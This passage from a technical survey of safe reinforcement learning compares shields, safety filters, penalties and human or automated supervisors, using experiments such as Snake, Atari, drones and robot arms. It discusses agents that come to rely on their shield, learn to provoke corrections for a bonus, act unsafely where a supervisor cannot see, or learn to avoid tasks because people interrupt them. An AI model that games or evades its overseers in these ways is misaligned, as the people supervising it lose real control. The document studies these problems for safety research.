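|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | Similar to SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Fewer than SAC or CPO | Similar to SAC | Similar to SAC |
| SAC | Most on Circle | High | Below rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal | Lower, but caught up with more training | Very low, then similar to SAC with more training |

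The rollout-based filter also sped up learning on Circle. An agent that tries to drive faster there tends to hit the walls, and the filter let it keep collecting useful experience. On Goal, the car could often reach the target without going near an obstacle, so the filter made less difference.

These results count against the belief that filters must reduce performance, but they don't show that a robot could learn safely from scratch. Before the comparison began, the fallback policy trained for 2 million steps in a simulator, 20 times as many as the agents had for the Goal task. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator that predicts the car's movements correctly. Because it rejects any action after which the fallback policy cannot stop the car in time, it may block some safe actions. The theorem's guarantee of the best safe return therefore doesn't strictly apply to it, although its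 returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose A1 is also icy, but the model lists it as dry. The shield lets the robot start in A1 and requires a lane change. If that change and the next two fail, the robot falls into the hole. With a correct model, the program would have marked A1 as dangerous and the robot would not have started there.

The shield designed by Alshiekh and colleagues stops protecting the agent once an observation contradicts the model. The program counts such events as safe because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The shield would then let a robot that slid from A1 to A2 make any move, including driving straight on towards the hole. A designer who expects errors in the model therefore needs a separate emergency rule, such as braking.

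A shield can fail if the robot misreads its surroundings, even when the shield's model of the robot's movement is correct. For example, a shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked as a collision may not stop it from hitting a building that its camera fails to recognise.

Inaccurate probabilities are another source of error. Suppose a designer sets a risk limit of 0.09 and estimates the Short route's risk from the accident rate in 100 tests. The true rate is 0.1, so the shield should block the route. But there is a 45% chance of nine or fewer accidents in the tests, in which case the shield allows the route.

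In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace single estimates with ranges that very probably contain the true values. Their shield tracks the remaining risk budget and keeps the risk within its limit even for the worst values in those ranges. In their experiments, the shield kept the agents safe, and rewards improved as more data narrowed the ranges. Shields based on single estimates sometimes violated the limit.

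### When the filter is too strict

Caution about the model can make a shield block safe actions. Suppose the robot has a third route, Medium, that earns 8 points and never leads to an accident, but the model wrongly marks it as dangerous. The filter never outputs Medium, so the proof step that matches proposals with safe actions fails. The robot converges to 6 points instead of 8. As with a safe set that stops growing too early, more training won't correct this.

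*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the choice between robust and optimistic shields with an action whose risk is between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and allows it, so the agent can gather data about the true risk but may exceed the limit. A robust shield can block so many actions that the agent never collects the data needed to relax it.

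The method recomputes the shield as data come in, so that it can become less strict during training. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adapts its shield, in this case when the environment stops matching the model. As conditions changed in a mine-pump task and an Atari game, its agents followed the safety rules and earned near-optimal rewards, while fixed controllers could do much worse. But the filtering theorem requires a fixed filter, so it does not cover a shield that keeps changing.

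## What an agent learns behind a shield

Under the filtering theorem, a robot that proposes Short on every trip ranks as highly as one that always proposes Long, because the filter makes both of them drive Long. The two robots drive differently only when the filter is removed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists three ways to combine a filter with learning. An engineer can add the filter only at deployment, but the policy may then never learn to act safely. Using the filter during training makes exploration safer, but the policy may come to rely on it. The third way is to train the policy on safety signals, such as the size of each correction, so that it learns to propose safe actions itself.

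### Why both proposals look the same

Suppose a shield replaces every proposed Short trip with a Long one, so both proposals earn 6 points. A policy-gradient robot that starts out proposing each with equal probability compares each trip's 6 points with an average of 6, so it never changes its probabilities. If the operator removes the shield after a thousand deliveries, the robot still proposes Short half the time and has about 50 accidents in the next thousand.

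Crediting the 6 points to the executed action, as the textbook recommends for value estimates, doesn't solve this, because the robot then never updates its estimate for Short. If that estimate starts at 0, the robot happens to prefer Long. If it starts at 20, a robot that picks the action with the highest estimate proposes Short forever.

A penalty of 1 point for each blocked proposal breaks the tie. Proposing Short is now worth 5 and proposing Long 6, so the robot learns to propose Long without having an accident. Any positive penalty for blocked proposals would work here, whereas a penalty for accidents had to exceed 40. But once the operator removes the shield and the penalty for blocked proposals, the robot keeps preferring Long only if it stops learning or its reward accounts for accidents.

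What the agent learns also depends on the replacement action. If the shield kept the robot in the depot whenever it proposed Short, that proposal would earn 0, and the robot would learn to propose Long without any penalty. The agent therefore learns less when the shield substitutes a good action than when it substitutes a bad one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the continuous version of this problem action aliasing. If a filter limits a car to 50 km/h, proposed speeds of 60 and 150 both become 50 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which proposal is closer to being safe. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, because a flat penalty would be the same for 60 and 150.

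### The Snake experiments

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent can learn a safe policy behind a shield, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before the opponent finishes, or by cutting off the other snake. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the collision risk of each exit at the next crossing and blocks those that are too risky.

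The agent earned 10 points per apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. Könighofer and colleagues chose these rewards to encourage it to cut off its opponent, which means getting dangerously close. They trained four versions for 270,000 steps each:

- one without a shield;
- one with a strict shield, which blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%;
- one with the strict shield and a charge of 100 points for each blocked action;
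- one with a permissive shield, which tolerated risks of up to 50%, and the same charge.

The penalty applied to every action the shield blocked in a given state, so the agent could learn that an action was blocked without proposing it. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
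|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield and charge | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Permissive shield and charge | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

How the agent had trained made little difference when the shield was in place. Without the shield, the agent trained behind a strict one won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. Penalties closed less than half of that gap. During training the order was reversed, and all three shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one.

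Könighofer and colleagues also trained a more cautious agent, which earned 30 points per apple and nothing for cutting off its opponent. At regular intervals they tested its policies without a shield, and the policy trained without one again had the fewest collisions. The strict shield with a penalty led to markedly fewer collisions than the other two shielded versions.

They explain the plain shield's failure much as in the robot example: the agent never receives a negative reward for an unsafe action, so the action can look like a safe alternative. For the penalized agents, they suggest that the penalty comes too early. It applies to an action that might lead to a collision several moves later, while an unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes the crash. The fixed size of the penalty may add to the problem, since under the strict shield an action with a 2% risk receives the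 same penalty as one that makes a collision certain.

The results come from one game, and the win counts from a single policy per training method. Each policy played 1,000 games, so the gap of 94 wins between the unshielded agent and the best penalized one is unlikely to come from luck in those games, but it could come from variation between training runs. The differences of up to 19 wins between the policies that played with a shield could easily be chance. The unshielded agent also learned by colliding, which is harmless in Snake but would defeat the purpose of a shield on a real machine.

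### Where charges worked better

In *CBF-RL* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues obtained much better results with penalties. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal in a flat area with obstacles. A filter based on a control barrier function limited the agent's speed towards the nearest obstacle to α times its distance from that obstacle. With α = 1 per second, for example, the agent could approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away. The penalty grew with how far a proposed action exceeded this limit and with the size of the filter's correction.

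The table shows how often each trained policy reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no charge | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Charge only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and charge | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent that had never had any protection. Adding the penalty during training more than doubled the agent's success rate without the filter. The penalty alone worked almost as well, so the filter mainly prevented collisions during training. Even so, the best unfiltered policy failed in about 7% of the environments, compared with 1% when the filter stayed on.

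Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, and ran it in the real world without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk straight at them, and it climbed stairs with steps up to 30 centimetres high. These demonstrations show that the method can transfer to a real robot, but they don't establish a failure rate.

The size of the penalty for corrections can determine the result. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with a filter that kept its position, speed and tilt within limits. They subtracted α times the squared size of each correction from the reward. The return measures only how closely the drone follows the path, and its maximum was 250.

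| Charge weight α | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The penalty weight that gave the best return with the filter produced a drone that flew very poorly without it. At α = 10, the drone flew equally well with or without the filter. Every policy in the study still broke the limits once the filter was removed, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. The violations occurred partly because the designers had set the position limits 5% inside the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them.

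A broader benchmark, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also found that agents did best when they lost reward for actions that the safety mechanism changed. Könighofer and colleagues' weaker results may be due to the flat penalty, the game or both, and none of these experiments separates the two effects.

### Fading the shield out

A designer can gradually expose the agent to the consequences of its own choices instead of adding a penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, then applied the shield with a probability that they lowered from 1 to 0. Some unsafe choices then went through, and the agent received the negative reward for them.

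They compared this with switching the shield off all at once. The table shows the number of violations for a policy-gradient agent, averaged over six small grid tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode could contain at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
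| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

Fading the shield works only if harm lowers the agent's reward. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, a violation took up to 1,000 points from the agent or ended the episode before it could earn its reward. A delivery robot with no penalty for accidents would discover the 10 points on the Short route as soon as the shield let it take that route once.

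With a penalty of 50 per accident, an unshielded Short trip is worth 5 points. If the shield is active with probability p, proposing Short is worth 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p, and proposing Long is worth 6. At p = 0.9 the difference is only 0.1 points, and one Short proposal in a hundred ends in an accident. The robot therefore gets only a weak signal to prefer Long at first, when its risk is low, and the signal becomes clear only after most of the protection is gone.

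Even the faded shield allowed 27 violations during learning. Carr and colleagues suggest the method when a shield is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical to safety.

### SAILR: training the agent to avoid interventions

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method for agents that must eventually run alone. Some protection is available only during training, for instance because it needs too much computing power. Their algorithm, SAILR, uses a backup policy μ that is known to be safe from the starting state but may be poor at the task. It also needs an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. SAILR intervenes when

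Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

where Q̄(s, μ) is the risk if the backup policy acts immediately and η is a threshold. With η = 0.05, it blocks an action with a risk of 0.3 if the backup's risk is 0.1. If both risks are 0.9, it does nothing, because an intervention wouldn't help.

When SAILR intervenes, the backup policy takes control of the real machine, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the episode ends at the blocked action with a reward of −1. SAILR assumes ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, so the delivery robot's 10 and 6 points become 1 and 0.6. If the backup policy drives Long, a proposed Short trip would add 0.1 to the risk, so SAILR intervenes. The robot completes the delivery by the Long route, but its learning algorithm receives −1 for Short. Any standard algorithm can then learn from these records to propose Long.

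Wagener and colleagues prove a guarantee for the final policy when it runs without interventions. Its risk is at most

Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here σ bounds how far the risk estimate can err on the low side in a single step, and ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible in the modified task. If σ, η and ε are all zero, the agent alone is at least as safe as its backup policy is estimated to be.

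The bound is sensitive to small errors. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the permitted risk, and a threshold of 0.01 adds 1, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The return can be as high as 100, so a policy that falls 1% short of it can have an ε of 1, which also makes the bound useless. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless the learning algorithm comes very close to the optimum.

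SAILR must also leave at least one action allowed in every state where it would block another. Otherwise the best policy may be to collect reward on the way to a state where an intervention is inevitable and accept the −1 at the end. Wagener and colleagues prove that their rule meets this condition and that the best policy in the modified task then never triggers an intervention.

The experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* show why the condition matters. In one task, a simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple intervention rule, which predicted the height after the next action, prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe on their own. This was probably because, by the time the rule stepped in, often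 no action could have avoided an intervention. Methods that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without help.

All versions of SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than CPO and a primal-dual method, and they got about as much reward as CPO after training. In a simpler task, adapted from the circling experiments with CPO, SAILR did better than these methods on reward and on safety both during and after training.

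### Repeated triggering and excessive caution

An agent that relies on its filter may trigger it at almost every step. The policy moves the machine towards the limit and the filter moves it back, causing a jerky motion that engineers call chattering. This is most likely when the policy was trained without the filter and so never learned how the corrections affect its task.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this effect on their simulated drone. A policy trained without a filter had a return of 222.1 on its own and 200.2 with one added. A policy trained with the filter and a charge weight of 1 reached 214.1 with it, and its rotor commands changed less than half as fast. On a real drone, the same kind of training raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375. A plain penalty for violations did nearly as well there, with a return of 311.7 and smoother control.

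Training with the filter can teach an agent to trigger it less often, even without a penalty for each override, if overrides hurt the agent's performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that play a competitive game and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The delivery robot has no such reason to change, because an override doesn't reduce its reward.

A penalty for blocked proposals can also make an agent avoid states that are safe but close to the limit. Suppose a third route runs ten steps along a canal and earns 7 points. The shield blocks any turn towards the water, so the route is safe. If the robot makes a random move one time in ten, and half of those moves are towards the water, it makes 0.5 blocked proposals per trip on average. With a penalty of 1 per blocked proposal, the canal route is worth 6.5 points, more than Long. With a penalty of 5,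 it is worth 4.5, so a robot that learns with Sarsa chooses Long. Q-learning ignores future random moves, as it does in the cliff example, so it would still value the canal route at 7.

The drone's lower return at α = 100 fits this pattern. SAILR has a similar limitation because it teaches the agent to avoid every action that would trigger an intervention, including some that the best safe policy might need. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a weight for safety by alternating between steps that improve task performance and blocks of steps that correct unsafe behaviour.

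### When reliance matters

If the same filter stays in place and works, relying on it does not make the agent less safe, and under the conditions of the filtering theorem it does not reduce reward. Some designers accept this reliance deliberately. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a learned filter, leaves safety out of the task reward, and deploys the policy and filter together, so the policy does not have to balance reward against safety.

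An unsafe policy can cause accidents when the shield fails. Suppose the delivery robot's shield fails at random on 1% of trips. A robot that always proposes Short then has about one accident per 1,000 deliveries, while one that has learned to propose Short on only 5% of trips has about one per 20,000. A safe policy therefore provides a second layer of protection, as long as the policy and the shield don't tend to fail in the same situations.

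An agent that is penalized when its shield blocks an action learns to avoid what the shield blocks. If the shield's model omits a hazard, such as ice in a cell that it lists as dry, neither the shield nor the penalties give the agent a reason to avoid it. The agent may well meet such hazards in a new environment.

Reliance on the shield is easy to overlook because, with the shield on, a robot that proposes Short on every trip has the same driving record as one that never does. An operator can tell them apart by logging proposed actions as well as executed ones, or by testing the policy alone in a simulator. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents with various safety mechanisms, penalties and learning algorithms, then evaluated them with and without the mechanisms. They concluded that training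 with a safety mechanism always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it.

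## Supervisors who block or replace actions

Unlike a shield, a human supervisor needs no formal model or list of forbidden outcomes. If the designer of the delivery robot forgot about flower beds, a shield would let the robot drive over them, but a person watching would see the damage and take the controls.

But people are slow, expensive and fallible. If a supervisor lets through one in five Short trips, a robot that always proposes Short still has about 20 accidents per thousand deliveries. People also react to the agent, and may watch less closely after a week of good driving or step in more often after a near miss. The convergence results for fixed shields and filters do not cover supervisors whose behavior changes in this way.

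### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could keep an agent safe throughout training. The supervisor decided what counted as a catastrophe and had to block any action that would be unacceptable even from a beginner. For example, a car that is still learning can be allowed to drive too slowly, but the supervisor must stop it from hitting a pedestrian.

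Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so "Trial without Error" chose one outcome in each of three games to stand in for a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A last-moment correction can prevent each of these, so the supervisor had to recognise danger but did not need to play well.

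The experiment had three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, a researcher watched a slowed-down game frame by frame. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it, a safe action took its place, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The team trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold so that it would block some harmless actions rather than miss a catastrophic one.
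3. The blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths from 5,000 to 100 per million frames. The remaining deaths occurred because the agent found situations that the learned blocker misjudged. An earlier version of the blocker allowed 20 times as many deaths, and the researchers improved it by spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training labels.

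The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, so for a catastrophe this simple, a person has to supervise only one agent.

### Forgetting a penalty

A comparison agent started under the same human supervision, but afterwards it received the penalties without having any actions blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, each penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in an episode, so a catastrophe could never bring a net gain. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped in any of the three games.

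Saunders and colleagues used Pong to investigate why an agent behind the blocker still proposed catastrophic actions. They counted these proposals, which the agent would have carried out without the blocker. One possible cause was chance, since the agent draws its actions at random and may occasionally draw a very unlikely one. Another was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. To separate the two, they made the agent always take its most probable action, set the learning rate to zero so that the policy stopped changing, or did both. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode.

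| Choice of action | Learning continues | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, but stopping the learning helped, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties, and updates that improve its play elsewhere can undo what it learned about the zone. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Without a blocker, it had to cause another catastrophe to relearn to avoid them.

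Freezing the policy is only a partial remedy. The agent can no longer improve, so a policy that is dangerous when the operator freezes it stays dangerous.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a blocker as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must view for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

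The supervision took so little time only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous work. One person working eight hours a day would need eleven months to train the blocker, even though the rule is simply to stay away from the bottom of the screen.

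Dangers that appear late in a task also increase the time a person must spend supervising. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and watching those frames would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to such games. They suggested agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the supervisor is still there to block them, and programs that call the supervisor only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar state. Such a program must detect every new danger, which is nearly as hard as blocking it.

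### Copying the correction

The penalty showed the Atari agents that an action had been blocked. When a supervisor takes over and steers, the robot also receives an example of better behaviour. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion et al., 2018) used such examples to teach a simulated quadrotor to land on a small platform. A person first flew several landings, and a neural network learned to imitate them. The person then watched the network fly and took over whenever it went astray, and these corrections were added to the training data. For the same amount of human input, this method produced better landings than demonstrations alone, and it needed 32% less data on average.

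A robot that only copies corrections is unlikely to surpass its supervisor, and it may learn to repair mistakes that it should have avoided. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of staying out of that situation.

### Storing the correction as data

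Reinforcement learning can use corrections without treating them as ideal. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a robot arm earns a reward only when a trained classifier detects that the task is complete. An operator can take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The system stores each correction twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience, and draws half of every training batch from each store. Corrections therefore get extra weight in training, but the robot can abandon them if other actions earn more reward.

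The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt over two pulleys. HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on all of them. The timing belt took 6 hours of training and the others took between 1 and 2.5 hours. Policies that imitated comparable or larger amounts of human data averaged a 49.7% success rate and worked more slowly. The human operator's share of control fell to zero during HIL-SERL's training.

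Success on the harder tasks depended heavily on the corrections. When the researchers replaced them with extra demonstrations, using 200 instead of the usual 20 to 30, success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on a car dashboard.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success. These make the value estimates too high, especially early in training, so that even states from which only the operator can finish the task get high values.

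### Counting the takeover as a penalty

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, needs no task reward. The robot receives −1 for the step just before a supervisor intervenes and 0 for every other step. SAILR used a similar signal, but computed it from a risk estimate instead of getting it from a person. RLIF relies on supervisors tending to intervene after bad actions. They don't have to know the best action, which helps because people can often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it.

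Luo and colleagues tested this assumption with simulated supervisors of different skill. The table gives scores for a two-legged walker, where a good reference policy scores 100. The last column shows the best of several methods that copy corrections.

| Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers follow bad actions | RLIF, takeovers at random times | Best copying method |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
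| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |

Copying the supervisor produced a walker about as good as the supervisor. RLIF produced a good walker even when the supervisor could barely walk, as long as the supervisor chose well when to step in. When the researchers also made the weakest supervisor choose badly when to step in, the RLIF score fell from 103 to 34.

A theorem in *RLIF* fits this pattern. It assumes, among other things, that the supervisor would never intervene against their own way of acting. The learned policy's return then falls short of the best possible by at most

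min(G_judge, G_act) + δε / (1 − γ).

G_act is the shortfall of the supervisor's own behaviour, and G_judge is the shortfall of the policy the supervisor has in mind when judging the robot. δ is how bad an action must be before the supervisor steps in, and ε is how often the robot departs from those two policies. The better of the supervisor's two abilities, acting or judging, therefore sets the limit, apart from an error term that grows with the supervisor's tolerance.

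Human operators then trained a real robot arm. After 20 minutes of training, it fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. In a second task, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) combined penalties with copying to train a real wheeled delivery robot. The method pushes the estimated value of an overridden action towards −1 and the value of the person's replacement towards +1. Ordinary value updates spread these numbers to earlier steps, and the policy also learns to copy the replacements. The robot had to drive along a corridor using only camera images. Training took less than 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervised driving. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials, and both methods used about the same amount of human data.

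| Task | Imitation only | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

These rates are impressive for so little training, but the robot still needs its supervisor because it hits or gets stuck near a walking person in one trial out of ten.

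### When avoiding takeovers means acting well

Suppose a supervisor stops the delivery robot every time it sets off on the Short route and otherwise leaves it alone. Under RLIF, Short earns −1, while Long and staying in the depot both earn 0. The robot learns to avoid Short, but it has no reason to deliver anything. If the supervisor also intervenes whenever the robot sits idle, only Long avoids a takeover, so the robot must do the job well to avoid one.

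*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes how the supervisor's rule for intervening determines which policies avoid interventions. If the supervisor intervenes against every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all interventions. If the supervisor intervenes against only one bad action in one state, many policies avoid interventions, and many of those are useless. In the paper's experiment with the game Lunar Lander, a simulated supervisor intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

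Their own method, RIFT, uses the robot's starting policy to choose among the policies that avoid interventions. It maximises the expected discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω · D(π, π₀),

where φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how far the new policy π departs from the starting policy π₀ in that state, and ω sets the weight of this departure. Suppose the delivery robot starts out choosing Short 70% of the time, Long 25% and the depot 5%. With a small ω, RIFT removes Short and keeps the other two in their old proportion, so the robot takes Long on about 83% of occasions and stays in the depot on 17%. RLIF, whose learning algorithm favours randomness between equally good actions, would split them evenly.

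RIFT landed the craft and did better than RLIF across several simulated tasks, especially when interventions carried little information. In some tests it learned ways of doing the task that neither the starting policy nor the simulated expert had used. But it needs a starting policy with some information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues gave it one that contained only information about how to avoid interventions, the success rate stayed at about 50%.

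A supervisor's habits can also make a robot too cautious. If a nervous supervisor always takes over at one junction, the robot learns to avoid it even though nothing has ever gone wrong there. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses a model to predict takeovers and notes that the predictions reflect the operator's habits and limited attention as well as real risk. The method therefore uses the predictions only in the policy update, not in the reward or value estimates.

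Supervisors can also fail to intervene when they should. If an agent makes a Short trip along a lane that the supervisor cannot see, the supervisor does not take over, so RLIF assigns the trip the same value as a Long trip. The learning rule determines whether an agent with an ordinary task reward also has an incentive to escape its supervisor.

### How people actually intervene

The simulated supervisors in the RLIF and RIFT experiments mostly responded to single bad actions. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot in three tasks and used a well-trained policy to score each moment. The robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as at other times. People mostly took over after the robot had made no progress for a while, and their corrections were often worse than ordinary demonstrations.

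Supervisors like these would not let the lander hover or the delivery robot sit in its depot, so avoiding takeovers is closer to doing the task. But they take over after the mistake, which makes it harder to find. If a robot acts ten times a second and the supervisor needs 0.8 seconds to react, RLIF's penalty falls about eight actions too late. If the robot has stalled, it may have gone wrong much earlier. When Pronovost and colleagues delayed the interventions in their tests, RLIF did worse, while RIFT held up. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last one. It also penalises only the first few takeovers in an episode, so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for success.

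When four people supervised robots in two simulated tasks, neither RLIF nor the HIL-SERL approach learned within the available training time. Both had succeeded almost every time in their original experiments. The tasks, supervisors and training budgets differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but the original success rates may not hold for other users.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method rewards the robot for the actions a person takes during a correction, to guide its exploration. Such a bonus can easily teach the robot to make mistakes in order to receive corrections. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, an action that provokes a takeover on the next step gains 0.9 in value. The method prevents this with two value estimates. One ignores the bonus. The other, which trains the policy, adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first estimate,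 so the bonus cannot raise the value of earlier actions. In tests with two-armed robots, the method put a bottle into a backpack pocket in 50% of 30 trials, while the strongest alternative never succeeded.

### Automating the supervisor

Several recent systems use another program, instead of a person, to make routine corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) detects when a robot's exploration has become unproductive and steers it back towards a promising state. The paper reports 57% fewer human interventions than earlier methods and an 8.6% higher success rate.

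Its successor, described in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns when to help while the robot is training. A scheduler chooses between three controllers: the robot's own policy, a program that steers the arm back to a recorded successful path, and a task-specific program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler receives the task reward but is penalized each time it uses either program and for long turns by any controller. The system also reserves regular periods in which the policy acts alone, and lengthens them when the policy does well. Otherwise, the scheduler could keep choosing a reliable program and miss improvements in the policy.

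The table shows averages over five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. AutoSERL, another automated method, guides the robot with a single demonstration.

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

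UniIntervene again saved much human work, but here it was no more successful than HIL-SERL. UniIntervene++ nearly eliminated human control but did not reduce the total amount of help, because people or programs still intervened in 56.04% of its training steps. The help declined as the robot improved. In a task where the robot moves a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%.

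The supervisor's work shifted partly to preparing the task-specific program. When Lin and colleagues removed that program and allowed no human corrections, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tested. They also kept a human override outside the scheduler's control. People used it mainly early in training, when the partly trained policy could enter unsafe states.

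## Which learning rules respond to being overridden

An agent with an ordinary task reward usually loses some of it when a supervisor steps in. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back in, so it gets nothing. Fetching is then worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so a robot that learns from these rewards stays indoors. The owner still wants boxes fetched from outside, but the interruptions have taught the robot not to fetch them.

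Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose each accident takes 50 points off the delivery robot's score, so that Short is worth 5 and Long 6. If a supervisor stops exactly those Short trips that are about to end in an accident, and the designer deletes them, every remaining Short trip earns 10 and the robot learns to prefer Short.

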